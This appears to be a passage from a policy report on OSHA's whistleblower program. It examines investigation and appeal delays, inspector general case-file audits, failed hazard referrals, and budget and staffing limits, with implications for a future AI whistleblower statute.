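| 30 | 174 | 12% | 212 | 242 |
| 60 | 1,747 | 23% | 180 | 240 |
| 90 | 2,554 | 33% | 146 | 236 |

Cases that missed the deadline took about eight months, whether Congress had allowed one month or three. OSHA officials told the auditors that they did not regard the deadlines as legal requirements and that courts had not penalized the agency for missing them. The law firm Pillsbury likewise describes the 90-day limit in section 11(c) as "directory", meaning that it guides the agency but missing it does not invalidate the case.

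Some of the delay came before investigations began. In the late cases, OSHA took an average of 20 days to assign the complaint to an investigator, though its standard practice was to contact the worker within five days of filing.

The 2016 and 2018 figures are from Bloomberg Government's *Whistleblower Complaints Up; Investigator Count Down*, which also gives separate averages for section 11(c): 252 days in 2016 and 272 in 2018. If section 11(c) had its usual share of the caseload, about 68%, investigations under the other statutes must have averaged around 310 days in 2018. AI complaints would belong to that slower group. The gap is fairly small, given that a securities fraud case can be much more complicated than a dispute over an unguarded machine.

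Completion times stayed at a little over nine months from 2016 to early 2020. But at a public meeting OSHA held in May 2020, some workers described an investigation that had lasted two and a half years.

For 2024 the available figure is pending age, the average time that open cases have been open. OSHA reports it as 187 days in one passage of its fiscal 2027 budget justification and 184 in another, about twice the 90 days that section 11(c) allows for completing a case. These figures do not show that OSHA has become faster since 2020, because a pending age of 187 days is compatible with investigations that take 279 days or longer.

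OSHA's targets have also moved far from the statutory deadlines. In GAO's 2009 report, officials said they judged performance against a 90-day average for all investigations. By fiscal 2016, the goal was to finish within 360 days. The target for 2025 was an average age of no more than 300 days for pending cases, which OSHA would have met even if the average had risen by more than 110 days from its 2024 level. The average fell to 151 days. The 2026 target is 260 days, so the average could rise by 70% and OSHA would still meet it. The 2027 target of 185 days is stricter, but it would only return the average to about its 2024 level.

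### How long appeals add

GAO found that the administrative law judges' dates were reliable. The judges closed 207 whistleblower cases in fiscal 2007, taking an average of 267 days each, or about nine months. The Administrative Review Board's database was less reliable than OSHA's. Its closing date did not match the decision letter in 84% of cases, so GAO used the case files to determine how long 109 of the board's 120 closed cases took.

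| Field | Cases before judges | Average days (range) | Cases before the board | Range in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (AIR21) | 18 | 279 (49 to 553) | 10 | 469 to 2,015 |
| Pollution (six environmental laws) | 15 | 363 (45 to 945) | 9 | 406 to 1,071 |
| Nuclear power | 18 | 247 (79 to 518) | 4 | 674 to 1,001 |
| Pipelines | 2 | 311 (172 to 450) | 0 | n/a |
| Corporate fraud (Sarbanes-Oxley) | 99 | 243 (25 to 1,106) | 15 | 50 to 945 |
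| Trucking | 55 | 284 (10 to 812) | 71 | 32 to 1,917 |
| All | 207 | 267 (10 to 1,106) | 109 | 32 to 2,015 |

The judges' average case time understates the wait for a worker who gets a hearing, because it includes cases that settled, cases that workers withdrew and appeals that the judges dismissed as late. Judges told GAO that a decision needing one month of work took several months to write because they had other cases. The trucking law allows 60 days for the hearing stage, and the judges met that deadline in 4 of 55 cases.

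The board's quick cases were probably not real disputes, because the board at the time had to review every trucking decision automatically, including settlements the parties had already reached before a judge. The aviation, environmental and nuclear cases each took the board at least 13 months, though board officials thought six to eight months would be realistic. An aviation worker with an average wait before the judge and the fastest of the ten board reviews would have spent 748 days on appeal, not counting OSHA's investigation.

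The Labor Department's companion volume to the OSHA budget justification for fiscal 2027 has more recent figures for both bodies. It lists a "pendency" of 14 months for the judges' whistleblower docket in 2025, which is how long the judges would need to clear their 725 pending cases at that year's rate of 631 closures. Pendency doesn't measure completion times or the age of open cases. But the judges also received 631 new cases that year, so the docket was stable and 14 months is a reasonable estimate of how long a typical case takes. The estimate is less certain for whistleblower cases alone, because the docket also includes wage disputes and other labor cases.

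The department expects this to get worse. It projects 600 new cases a year but only 500 closures, which would bring the figure to 20 months in 2026 and 22 in 2027. These projections may be too pessimistic, since the department had planned for 23 months in 2025 and did far better. But the judges who hear whistleblower cases also hear claims from civilian contractors injured at overseas military bases, and those claims rose from about 1,500 in 2019 to 8,793 in 2025. Any extra time the judges spend on whistleblower cases has to come from their other cases.

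The Review Board averaged 8.84 months per case in 2025, much shorter than the times GAO found for 2007, but it received 94 appeals and closed only 73. At that pace, the 84 appeals still pending would take nearly 14 months to clear. The board expects its average to rise to 12 months in 2026 and 2027.

The latest averages for each stage add up to about 32 months: nine for the investigation, 14 for the judge and nine for the board. Using the department's 2027 projections for the judges and the board, the total would be about 43 months. These totals are rough because the averages come from different years. The averages also include cases that ended early, so a worker who needed a full hearing and a full review would probably wait longer. An appeal to a federal court would add more time.

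The process is shorter for workers under section 11(c) because they have no hearing. In 2007, the committee that handled their requests for review took an average of four months, with a range of two to nine. At the start of fiscal 2025, open requests had been waiting an average of 332 days, though OSHA reduced that to 85 during the year. For a time, a worker could wait most of a year for OSHA's decision and about as long again for a review of the file.

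OSHA took 305 days to rule against the trucking worker who left for federal court in 2026. Even if his statute set the longer of the usual kick-out periods, 210 days, he could have gone to court three months before that ruling. After the ruling, he waited another 205 days for a hearing, which had still not taken place when he left the department's process 510 days after filing.

Under most of the newer statutes, the average investigation also lasts longer than the waiting period for a kick-out, so a worker who can afford a lawyer can often go to federal court without waiting for OSHA to finish.

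### What delay costs each side

A worker who lost a job paying $20 an hour and found no other work would miss about $32,000 in pay over a 279-day investigation. That is six times the average section 11(c) settlement in 2007, when investigations were probably shorter. An order for back pay can eventually make up the loss, but most workers never get one, and a worker who is behind on rent may accept a poor settlement long before the case is decided.

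The employer's potential bill grows over the same period, and for that worker would reach about $111,000 after 32 months, before interest, damages or legal fees. This should encourage a company with a weak case to settle early, but one that expects to win, or expects the worker to run out of money, has much less reason to hurry. Employers' lawyers may also cause some of the delay, since both OSHA and the judges told GAO that requests for extensions slow cases down.

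Delays hurt both workers and employers because evidence becomes harder to gather. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General warned in 2020 that slow investigations can lead to the loss of key evidence and witnesses. Perez, of the employment law firm Jackson Lewis, told Bloomberg Government that OSHA may have a complaint for months before it contacts the employer, and by then the worker's colleagues and supervisors can be hard to find.

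The burden of proof affects which side a missing witness hurts more. Under section 11(c), gaps in the evidence tend to favor the employer. Under the AIR21 procedure, a few emails may be enough to meet the worker's burden. The employer then faces a heavier one, which it could struggle to meet if the manager who made the decision has left and remembers little.

Reinstatement loses value faster than any other remedy. Even under the AIR21 procedure, OSHA can order it only after finishing its investigation. After nine months or more, many workers have taken another job or moved away, and the company may have filled or abolished the old position. This may be one reason so few of the successful complaints in 2014 ended in reinstatement.

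OSHA acknowledges in its budget justification that a large backlog could also deter workers from reporting hazards or violations, because they fear that a retaliation claim would take too long. It doesn't estimate how many workers stay quiet for that reason, and they can't be counted from complaint records, which don't include workers who decide not to report anything.

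## Case-file audits: how well complaints are investigated

OSHA's investigators often skip steps that their own manual requires, such as interviewing the worker's witnesses. Three audits by the Labor Department's inspector general found at least one missed step in 80%, then 18%, then 96% of cases. Each audit tested different steps on different cases, which may explain much of the variation. None of the audits assessed whether OSHA had reached the right result.

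In a case-file audit, auditors read the records an investigator kept on a closed case, including phone logs, notes, recordings and letters, and look for evidence of each required step. If an investigator called a witness but made no note of it, the auditors count the call as missed. The error rates therefore reflect both poor investigating and poor record-keeping.

### Which steps investigators skipped in 2009

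For its 2010 audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General reviewed 159 investigations under section 11(c), the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the trucking law, which together accounted for 87% of OSHA's caseload. All 159 had ended in a dismissal, withdrawal or settlement in the year to October 2009. They came from the Philadelphia, Atlanta, Chicago and Denver regions, and the auditors used them to estimate error rates for all 1,568 such cases nationwide.

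The auditors chose eight steps from the manual, and an official in OSHA's national whistleblower office agreed that all eight were essential. For each case, the auditors left out any step that did not apply, such as interviewing witnesses when the worker had withdrawn the complaint early.

| Step | Files it applied to | Estimated share missed | 90% confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview the worker formally | 135 | 23% | 14% to 33% |
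| Record that interview or get a signed statement | 99 | 22% | 13% to 32% |
| Ask the worker for witnesses | 127 | 44% | 35% to 52% |
| Try to interview all the worker's relevant witnesses | 51 | 37% | 24% to 50% |
| Record those interviews or get signed statements | 38 | 38% | 23% to 53% |
| Do at least some of the work in person | 129 | 46% | 35% to 56% |
| Let the worker answer the employer's defense | 104 | 38% | 28% to 48% |
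| Hold a closing conference with the worker | 99 | 15% | 8% to 22% |

The auditors estimated that 80% of investigations missed at least one applicable step, with a range of 72% to 87%. Across the sampled files, investigators missed 253 of 782 applicable steps, or about a third. A typical file had about five applicable steps and lacked one or two of them. This is bad, but the 80% figure makes it sound worse than it is, because the more steps apply to an investigation, the more likely it is to miss at least one.

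The in-person step is the most debatable, because the manual asked for in-person work only "when practical", and OSHA officials told the auditors that backlogs and travel distances often ruled it out. Without that step, the overall estimate falls to 74%. But backlogs can't fully explain the lack of in-person work. Philadelphia's investigators averaged nine open cases each and did 68% of their cases entirely by phone or email, while Chicago's averaged 12 and did only 19% that way.

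Investigators probably hurt workers most when they failed to look for the workers' witnesses or to let workers answer the employer's defense. In 44% of cases, the investigator did nothing to find the worker's witnesses beyond mailing a form letter or questionnaire. In 38%, there was no sign that the worker got an adequate chance to answer the employer's account. An investigator who skips both steps has little evidence beyond the two sides' claims, and a worker who has to show that retaliation occurred will usually lose on that evidence.

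Supervisors should have caught these gaps, but the auditors found no evidence of the required supervisory review in half of all cases. None of the 39 supervisors in the four regions had completed both national courses that investigators had to take. Three of the six supervisors the auditors interviewed had little or no experience with whistleblower investigations.

Some regions had also made up their own rules. One recorded a withdrawal, rather than a dismissal, whenever an investigator couldn't reach the worker, so the worker lost the right to appeal. Two others gave workers 5 days to answer a final letter before closing the case, though the manual allowed 10.

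David Michaels, who then headed OSHA, agreed with all the recommendations. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that he promised a "top to bottom" review of the program and said OSHA was hiring investigators and rewriting its policies. Michaels may have found it easy to agree because OSHA had decided every case in the sample before the Senate confirmed him in December 2009.

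Whistleblower Network News' *DOL Inspector General finds flaws in most OSHA whistleblower investigations* (2010) pointed out that timing. The article also wrongly objected that the auditors had never counted how many files failed overall, and had inferred the 80% by assuming that errors on different steps were unrelated. The auditors counted 116 failures among the 148 files to which the test applied, then weighted that result to represent the whole country.

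### How much investigations had improved by 2014

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General repeated the audit in 2015 and reported a large improvement. OSHA had missed at least one of seven steps in 24 (18%) of 132 closed complaints from the New York, Atlanta and Dallas regions. The auditors were 95% confident that at least 957 workers nationwide, or 12% of those whose complaints OSHA had closed, had not received a complete review.

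| Step | Complaints it applied to | Missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact the worker as required | 132 | 11 | 8% |
| Contact the employer as required | 60 | 7 | 12% |
| Identify and contact witnesses | 33 | 7 | 21% |
| Address each required element of a retaliation claim | 98 | 7 | 7% |
| Supervisory review | 130 | 12 | 9% |
| Notify the worker of the decision | 130 | 1 | 1% |
| Notify the worker of appeal rights | 89 | 4 | 4% |

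The new test was easier because it had no separate steps for in-person work, signed statements, the worker's chance to answer the employer or the closing conference. In 2010, investigators had missed the in-person work more often than any other step.

The samples also differed. The 2010 audit covered only investigations, but the 2015 sample was drawn from 8,035 complaints, of which 4,676 had been closed at screening. Those cases give an investigator much less to get wrong. The requirement to contact the employer applied to only 60 of the 132 sampled complaints, which is presumably close to the number OSHA investigated. Even if all 24 complaints with handling errors were among those 60, the error rate for investigations would be 40%. That is half the 2010 figure, so investigations probably did improve, though the easier test must account for part of the drop.

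The two audits can be compared more fairly on supervision, because both tested it in a similar way. The share of cases with no evidence of review fell from 50% to 9%. In 7 of the 12 cases that failed in the later audit, a supervisor had done the investigation and nobody else had checked it.

OSHA agreed with the recommendations but thought the auditors had overstated the errors. Much of the dispute concerned four weak complaints that workers had refused to let OSHA close at screening. Investigators opened and dismissed each one at the same time, with one letter instead of two. The auditors accepted that this might be a sensible way to deal with frivolous claims, but the manual didn't allow it, so they marked each of the four as an error in contacting the worker and an error in contacting the employer. Leaving out those four and the seven that supervisors investigated themselves would lower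 the overall error rate to as little as 10%.

Some of the remaining faults were serious. In 4 of the 33 complaints where the witness step applied, investigators had not tried to interview witnesses the worker named. In another case, OSHA dismissed a complaint as late even though the worker had an accepted excuse.

The auditors also read 12 complaints from workers to the inspector general's hotline. In seven, the worker said that the investigator was hard to reach, rushed the case or failed to hand over documents. People who call a hotline are not a representative sample, but their complaints are consistent with the errors in the files.

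### Guidance on new statutes

Both audits found that investigators were handling complaints under new laws without written instructions. In 2010 the manual was seven years old and did not cover three statutes OSHA had begun enforcing since then, including the rail law. Some staff were working from a 2007 draft that OSHA had never issued. OSHA published a new manual in 2011, but by 2015 it lacked the specific requirements of the five newest statutes. Those five accounted for 9% of the cases OSHA had closed outside section 11(c).

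Expertise was also limited. Of the four regions in the 2010 audit, only Chicago had a designated expert on any statute, and that expert covered Sarbanes-Oxley. In 2015 managers agreed that investigators needed more training, and staff said the advanced course was too rushed to cover the more complex laws.

When Congress protected car industry whistleblowers in 2012, OSHA told its investigators to follow the procedures for consumer products until it had written new ones, according to a March 2014 GAO report. That was reasonable because the two laws were similar. OSHA could at first handle an AI statute that copies the AIR21 procedure the same way. Investigators could use the borrowed procedures to run a case, but not to judge whether an engineer's worry about a model was reasonable.

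### Hazards that OSHA did not pass on

Regulators can learn of hazards from retaliation complaints, but the 2015 audit found that OSHA often failed to pass this information on to them.

The auditors compared OSHA's records with those of the Transportation Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Workers had filed 966 complaints under the two agencies' laws, and 23% of the alleged violations that the auditors reviewed had never reached the right agency. If that rate holds for all 966, OSHA failed to pass on about 220. OSHA sometimes withheld the information because the worker had settled or was uneasy about OSHA contacting the regulator. The worker's unease is a good reason to withhold it, but a settlement is not, because compensating a worker for lost wages doesn't fix a hazard such as faulty brakes.

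Other reports reached the Transportation Department late, and its officials told the auditors that such delays made it harder for them to investigate. Sixty complaints, or 32% of those in the department's records, were late. OSHA took an average of 197 days to report the violations, though that figure seems to cover only the late ones. One complaint from May 2010 did not reach the department until January 2013.

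For 10 of the 31 workplace safety investigations in the sample, OSHA also could not show that its whistleblower staff had notified its enforcement staff. OSHA said that enforcement staff generally took the initial complaint and so would already have known about the hazard. This may be true of many of the 10, but OSHA kept no record of internal referrals that could confirm it. OSHA disputed the auditors' method for both findings, and the auditors replied that OSHA had given them no evidence to the contrary.

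In its report from the year before, GAO reviewed the written agreements behind these referrals. OSHA had agreements with only two transport regulators, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Railroad Administration. Both agreements required OSHA to send over every complaint and finding, but neither assigned anyone to track what happened next. The aviation agreement also didn't specify which agency would train staff to recognize cases that belonged to the other. OSHA replied that its agreements already followed good practice, but conceded that the agencies could carry them out better. GAO didn't review a sample of referrals, so it couldn't test how well the agreements were carried out, and the inspector general's figures are the better evidence of what went wrong.

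Referrals in the other direction depended on the worker. The aviation regulator would tell a mechanic who reported being fired that only OSHA could help, but it did not forward the complaint, so the mechanic had to contact OSHA personally. A worker who started at the wrong agency could lose much of the 90-day filing period.

As early as 1988, GAO found that OSHA and the trucking regulator had no procedures for giving the regulator information from drivers' complaints. In 2014 the two agencies were still working on an agreement.

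OSHA and the auto safety regulator decided they did not need a referral agreement for car workers' complaints because so few were coming in, with only one in fiscal 2013. GAO objected that the law was new and that a low count could just as well mean workers were unaware of their rights or afraid to use them. A statute for AI workers would probably also produce few complaints in its first years, and agencies could use the same reasoning to go without a referral agreement.

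### The disclosure from Region IX

The worst audit results came from OSHA's Region IX, which is based in San Francisco and covers California, Nevada, Arizona, Hawaii and several Pacific territories. A former OSHA investigator had alleged to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that receives disclosures of wrongdoing from government employees, that the region was failing to protect the people who complained to it. The Special Counsel found a substantial likelihood of lawbreaking and gross mismanagement and referred the matter in July 2018 to the Secretary of Labor, who asked the inspector general to look into it.

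The inspector general's summary doesn't name the investigator, who worked for OSHA from 2010 to 2015. The description fits Darrell Whitman, who took similar allegations to NBC Bay Area in early 2015 and said the Special Counsel was looking into them. According to Silverstein (2016), Whitman filed a further claim in April 2016, alleging that the San Francisco office routinely dumped legitimate complaints.

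The resulting audit appeared in November 2020, three months after the one on OSHA's handling of pandemic complaints. *OIG Clears OSHA Office of Misconduct but Documents Major Problems with Handling* (Schweller, 2020) reported that the auditors tested 75 investigations from October 2010 to September 2018 and found that 72 of them (96%) had missed at least one of eight essential steps. The most common failures were in supervisory review and in contacting the worker. Sixty-six cases missed the statutory deadline by an average of 634 days, so they lasted about 700 days on average, or nearly two years.

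The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General described these results as worse than in 2010 and 2015. This is clearly true of timeliness, because the national overrun in the 2015 audit was 163 days, but the comparison of missed steps is less certain.

| Audit | Cases tested | Regions | Steps | Missed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 159 investigations that ended without a merit finding | Philadelphia, Atlanta, Chicago, Denver | 8 | 80% |
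| 2015 | 132 closed complaints, many never investigated | New York, Atlanta, Dallas | 7 | 18% |
| 2020 | 75 investigations | San Francisco | 8 | 96% |

Supervisory review was one of the eight steps in 2020, but in 2010 the auditors tested it separately and found it missing half the time. If they had included it in 2010, and supervisors were as likely to skip a file that passed the other steps as one that failed, about 90% of the 2010 cases would have failed. That leaves a gap of around six percentage points between Region IX and the adjusted 2010 national estimate.

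The figures also don't show that OSHA as a whole got worse after 2015. The Region IX sample starts in 2010 and covers the full period of the 2015 audit, but the 2015 auditors did not visit San Francisco. Both results could be accurate for the same years if Region IX was much worse than New York, Atlanta and Dallas. An insider's complaint about the Region IX office prompted the audit there, so there is no reason to expect that office to be typical.

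The auditors attributed the results partly to caseloads, which in Region IX averaged about double the national figure. The region and OSHA's national office tried to reduce the backlog, but in fiscal 2018 the region's average caseload was still 57% above the national average. An investigator with too many cases will take longer to finish each one and may skip phone calls to save time.

But a high caseload can also be a result of slow work, because unfinished cases stay on an investigator's list. According to the 2010 audit, each investigator in the San Francisco region (Region IX) had an average of 25 open cases in fiscal 2009, which took 264 days to close. In the Philadelphia region, the figures were 9 cases and 100 days. If cases were arriving and closing at the same rate within each region, an investigator would have finished about 35 cases a year in San Francisco and 33 in Philadelphia.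 San Francisco's investigators therefore seem to have had a much longer queue, but not much more new work. A long queue is harmful because new complaints have to wait behind old ones, but it doesn't by itself explain how the office fell behind.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found no evidence of misconduct, lawbreaking or gross mismanagement when it examined the allegations that started the audit. Of the former investigator's 77 allegations, the auditors found 50 unsubstantiated and one with some merit, according to Schweller. These results do not rule out wrongdoing, because the auditors could not resolve the other 26. In two of those, the former investigator had provided no evidence and declined an interview, and in the other 24 the auditors lacked information or records.

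They had also relied partly on OSHA's own records to reject 47 of the allegations, even though they had just found the office's files incomplete. On gross mismanagement, they said they had too little information to tell whether the missed steps had seriously damaged OSHA's mission. OSHA accepted the recommendations and said strengthening the program remained a top priority.

There seems to have been no audit of whistleblower case files since then. The closest is a Department of Labor OIG (2023) audit of how OSHA's safety inspectors respond to hazard reports. The OIG criticized OSHA for having no method for deciding when to interview complainants and no process for documenting supervisors' reviews. These problems are similar to the two main failures in Region IX, but they were in a different part of the agency.

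OSHA was less receptive to this audit. Doug Parker, who then ran the agency, objected that the auditors were demanding policy changes based on a small sample whose results they had not projected to all cases, Safety+Health magazine reported. The Department of Labor OIG lists all three of the audit's recommendations as open.

### Whether missed steps cost workers their cases

The auditors did not test whether workers rarely won because OSHA investigated badly. They left the correctness of OSHA's decisions outside the audit, along with settlement procedures and complaints that staff had screened out. PEER's *Inspector General Rips OSHA Whistleblower Program* (2010), a press release from an advocacy group for public employees in environmental work, made that connection by joining the two best-known figures from 2010. It described the low success rate as apparently "a direct result of shoddy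 investigations".

The link could run the other way, since an investigator who has already concluded that a complaint is hopeless has little reason to look for another witness, and that conclusion will sometimes be right. About a fifth of the cases the sample represented also ended in settlements, so some of the investigations counted as failures still led to a payment for the worker.

The auditors tested all 13 investigations in the four regions that had ended in a merit finding, but they considered the group too small to project results from and gave none for it, so readers can't compare those files with the rest. If the 13 files had been far more complete, PEER's reading would have looked stronger, though the difference could have arisen only because investigators work harder on promising cases.

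Workers' results improved only slightly as the files improved. Under the same three statutes, 23% of cases in the 2010 audit's period ended in a merit finding or a settlement, compared with 27% in OSHA's outcome tables for 2018 to 2023. If missed steps had been causing many workers to lose their cases in 2009, and OSHA had since fixed most of the problem, the increase should have been larger. The missed steps may have mattered less than PEER believed, or investigations may have improved less than the fall from 80% to 18% suggests. The mix of complaints could also have changed, so this is only weak evidence against PEER's view.

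Individual cases give mixed evidence. In its 2015 reply to OSHA, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General mentioned a worker whose complaint had not received a complete review, and who obtained a settlement only after appealing to an administrative law judge. OSHA erred even more clearly with the complaint it wrongly treated as late.

A worker at Bell Helicopter filed three complaints under the aviation whistleblower law between 2005 and 2009. The Department of Labor OIG's *Whistleblower Protection Program Complaint* (2011) examined how OSHA had handled them, at the request of a House committee chairman. It found that the investigator never formally interviewed the worker, did not adequately check the company's defense and did not hold a closing conference. OSHA dismissed the third complaint without investigating it.

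But Bell had argued from the start that the aviation law did not cover it, because it was not an airline or an airline's contractor. Administrative law judges eventually agreed and dismissed the second and third complaints for that reason, though an appeal on the second was still pending when the audit came out. If the judges were right, no interview could have changed the outcome. The worker needed someone at OSHA to check coverage in 2005, but no rule then required a supervisor to do so. According to an email from the worker, the investigator had instead said she felt she could find a reason to go ahead.

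The judges, who hear cases afresh, provide the closest thing to a systematic second opinion. GAO reported that they dismissed 64 of the 123 transportation cases they closed in fiscal 2012. The other 59 presumably include withdrawals and moves to federal court as well as wins and settlements, so the judges did not side with the worker in all of them. And when a worker wins at a hearing after months of exchanging evidence with the company, that doesn't show that OSHA would have reached the same result with a little more investigation.

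Skipping an investigative step probably does the most harm under section 11(c), because workers get no hearing and evidence the investigator never collected may never be considered. Under the AIR21 procedure, a worker with enough time and money can still bring an overlooked witness before a judge.

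## Budgets, caseloads and staff surveys: the program's capacity

OSHA's whistleblower program lost about a fifth of its staff between fiscal 2025 and 2026, and OSHA's plan for 2026 implies that the number of pending cases will grow by about 780 during the year. Staff numbers seem to limit how many cases OSHA closes, but they explain less about why some regions have had two or three times as much work per investigator as others.

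### Statutes, complaints and staff since 2005

Staff numbers in the table are full-time equivalents (FTE), so two half-time employees count as one. They include managers and support staff as well as investigators.

| Fiscal year | Statutes | Complaints received | Cases docketed | Cases completed | Investigators | Staff (FTE) | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14 | – | 1,934 | – | – | – | – |
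| 2009 | 17 | – | 2,160 | – | 69 | – | – |
| 2012 | 22 | – | 2,787 | – | – | – | – |
| 2014 | 22 | 7,408 | – | 3,147 | 100 | – | – |
| 2018 | 22 | 9,566 | 3,007 | 2,924 | 76 | – | – |
| 2019 | 23 | – | 3,091 | 3,091 | – | 126 | – |
| 2020 | 23 | – | 3,448 | 3,122 | 77 | 120 | – |
| 2021 | 25 | – | 2,556 | 3,099 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 25 | – | 2,815 | – | – | 137 | $21.5m |
| 2023 | 25 | – | 3,243 | 3,649 | – | 145 | $22.5m |
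| 2024 | 25 | – | – | – | – | 130 | $22.5m |
| 2025 | 25 | 14,125 | 3,352 | 3,245 | – | 141 | $26.0m |
| 2026 (plan) | 25 | 13,701 | – | 2,574 | – | 114 | $22.5m |

Most of these counts come from OSHA and its auditors, including the completions in OSHA's *Data and Statistics for FY16 to FY21*. The docketed cases for 2005 and 2012 come from ISHN's *OSHA whistleblower claims* (2013), an article in a safety trade magazine, and the 2014 completions come from Safety News Alert. The complaint and investigator counts for 2014 and 2018 come from Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, which used OSHA data.

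The aviation law, passed in 2000, was OSHA's 12th whistleblower statute, according to OSHA's *50 Years of Protecting Workers from Retaliation*, so the number has roughly doubled since. But the eight statutes Congress has added since 2009 produced only 191 of the 3,243 cases docketed in 2023, according to OSHA. Nearly all the growth in docketed cases since 2009 came under section 11(c), which rose from 1,267 to 2,309, while all the other statutes together went from 893 to 934. An AI statute would therefore probably add few cases, though investigators would still have to learn it.

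Between 2018 and 2025, complaints rose by 48% and docketed cases by 11%, so screening has grown much faster than investigation. Someone has to read every complaint that OSHA turns away, and that person is often an investigator with open cases.

The program had $22.5 million in both 2023 and 2026, but that paid for 145 full-time-equivalent (FTE) staff in 2023 and 114 in 2026. The administration had requested $25 million for 2026, according to National Law Review. Congress gave OSHA as a whole $46.9 million more than the administration requested that year, but the whistleblower program received $2.5 million less than requested.

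The 2025 increase may have been smaller than it looks, because the $22.5 million listed for fiscal 2024 may leave out money added during the year. A budget record in OpenOMB's *Salaries and Expenses* shows that OSHA moved $2.5 million from state programs into whistleblower work that year.

OSHA's latest budget justification gives two 2025 staff figures for the whistleblower program, 141 (labeled as actual) and 114. The 141 figure is almost certainly right, because OSHA's total of 1,797 employees only adds up with it. It also implies pay and benefits of about $173,000 per FTE, close to the $180,000 for 2026, while 114 would imply $213,000. The 114 figure looks like an old estimate, since the 2026 request had already described it as unchanged from 2025.

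### What investigators told GAO in 2008

GAO sent an online survey to all 70 of OSHA's whistleblower investigators in February 2008, and 60 of them (86%) completed it. Of those, 80% said their caseload hindered them at least moderately in meeting deadlines. Slightly more cited the complexity of the evidence (85%) or the amount of it (83%), though the gap between 80% and 85% is three people. Nearly three-quarters cited the involvement of the employer's lawyers, and 55% cited that of the worker's lawyers.

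Regional officials thought an investigator could manage between 5 and 12 open cases at once, depending on the type of case. In October 2008 the national average was 16 open cases per investigator, and regional averages ranged from 6 to 35.

Forty-five percent of investigators said their equipment did not meet the needs of the job. About 27% needed a portable printer and didn't have one, and 13% needed a laptop. Portable printers matter because a witness who would sign a statement right after an interview may never return one that arrives by mail.

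More than half of the investigators spent their own money on work equipment, supplies or transportation in 2007, up to $2,000 in two regions. One had to buy a laptop to attend OSHA's mandatory training course. In three regions nearly all investigators had government cell phones, and in four regions none did.

Between a third and a half of respondents had received no training on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act or the aviation law, which OSHA considered two of its most complex statutes. The basic two-week course had concentrated on section 11(c). Nearly three-quarters said they needed more training on Sarbanes-Oxley than on any other statute. OSHA had redesigned the course to cover every statute, but only 24 investigators and supervisors had been able to take it by the time of GAO's report.

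Legal help was uneven too. Investigators in many regions could consult the Labor Department's regional lawyers, and the national whistleblower office often advised on hard cases. But neither had specialists in subjects such as securities law, partly because other agencies enforce the underlying rules. Supervisors also said they could not count on quick answers. Officials variously estimated that one Sarbanes-Oxley case took as much work as two to six section 11(c) cases. AI complaints would probably be at least as demanding as Sarbanes-Oxley cases, because they would involve unfamiliar technical evidence, well-funded employers and, at first, no case law.

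Investigators stand to gain from saying they need more resources, but it is hard to exaggerate about whether you have a work phone. The differences between regions suggest that some managers were buying the equipment while others were not. GAO did not assess whether investigators who lacked training or equipment did worse work, or whether OSHA had enough investigators.

OSHA objected that GAO had ignored its limited resources. GAO replied that the whistleblower program had no budget of its own, so OSHA could decide how much staff and money to give it. That is a fair answer for a modest cost like printers, but a weaker one for staff, because each additional whistleblower investigator would have meant one fewer person for other work, such as safety inspections.

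### Who controlled the program in 2010

Eighteen months later, GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2010) found that OSHA had not fully carried out any of GAO's eight earlier recommendations to the Labor Department that concerned OSHA. It also found that OSHA's ten regions ran their whistleblower work largely as they liked. They still applied different standards when screening complaints, and the national office could not enforce its policies because it lacked accurate data and access to the case files.

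In at least two regions, the supervisors who approved investigators' decisions had no formal whistleblower training. Just over 60% of investigators had taken or registered for a second mandatory course, which covered the statutes other than section 11(c). One senior official said some regions refused to send people because they saw no need for the course. In the Atlanta region, which was testing a faster way to handle section 11(c) appeals, the manager who had approved the original decision also drafted the response to the worker's appeal.

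Neither OSHA's regions nor its central budget office tracked whistleblower spending separately, and the regions had wide latitude to move staff and money between programs. In fiscal 2010, OSHA received funding for 25 more whistleblower investigators, an increase of more than a third. Some program officials feared that regions would use the new positions for other work, and the budget office wasn't checking whether they did.

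OSHA's enforcement directorate had proposed dividing the 25 positions by caseload and case complexity, and the head of OSHA endorsed the proposal. The final division was quite different, and some regional officials told GAO that they didn't know why. OSHA said it had explained the decision to all the regional administrators, but gave GAO no documents to support this.

| Region | New complaints, fiscal 2009 | Share outside section 11(c) and trucking | Investigators, January 2010 | New positions proposed | New positions received |
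|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 158 | 27% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| New York | 245 | 40% | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Philadelphia | 168 | 24% | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Atlanta | 442 | 19% | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Chicago | 467 | 16% | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Dallas | 218 | 33% | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Kansas City | 124 | 14% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Denver | 132 | 20% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| San Francisco | 122 | 69% | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Seattle | 84 | 43% | 3 | 2 | 1 |

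The last column uses the staffing numbers the regions reported in April 2010. Two months earlier, OSHA's headquarters had listed one fewer position for Boston and one more for Chicago.

If every complaint takes the same amount of work, the final division was better than the proposal. It left each region with between 18 and 28 complaints per investigator, against 14 to 31 under the proposal. But San Francisco, which later did badly in the 2020 case-file audit, had by far the largest share of complaints under the more complex statutes, and it got two new investigators. An even division of the work would have given it three if each of those complaints took twice as much work as a section 11(c) or trucking complaint, and five, as in the proposal, if each took four times as much.

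GAO also criticized OSHA for measuring the program only by speed, which could encourage investigators to close cases too early. It recommended that OSHA track the program's spending and staff separately and report them to Congress every year. OSHA's recent budget documents give the program its own line, which makes the cut in 2026 visible.

### The August 2020 pandemic audit

Investigators were already overloaded when the pandemic began. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that OSHA received 4,101 retaliation complaints from February to May 2020, 949 (30%) more than in the same months of 2019. The program's staff fell from 126 full-time equivalents in 2019 to 120 in 2020.

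Complaints related to COVID-19 accounted for more than the whole increase. Without those 1,618 complaints, OSHA would have received 2,483, about a fifth fewer than the year before. Many workplaces had closed, which may be why other complaints fell.

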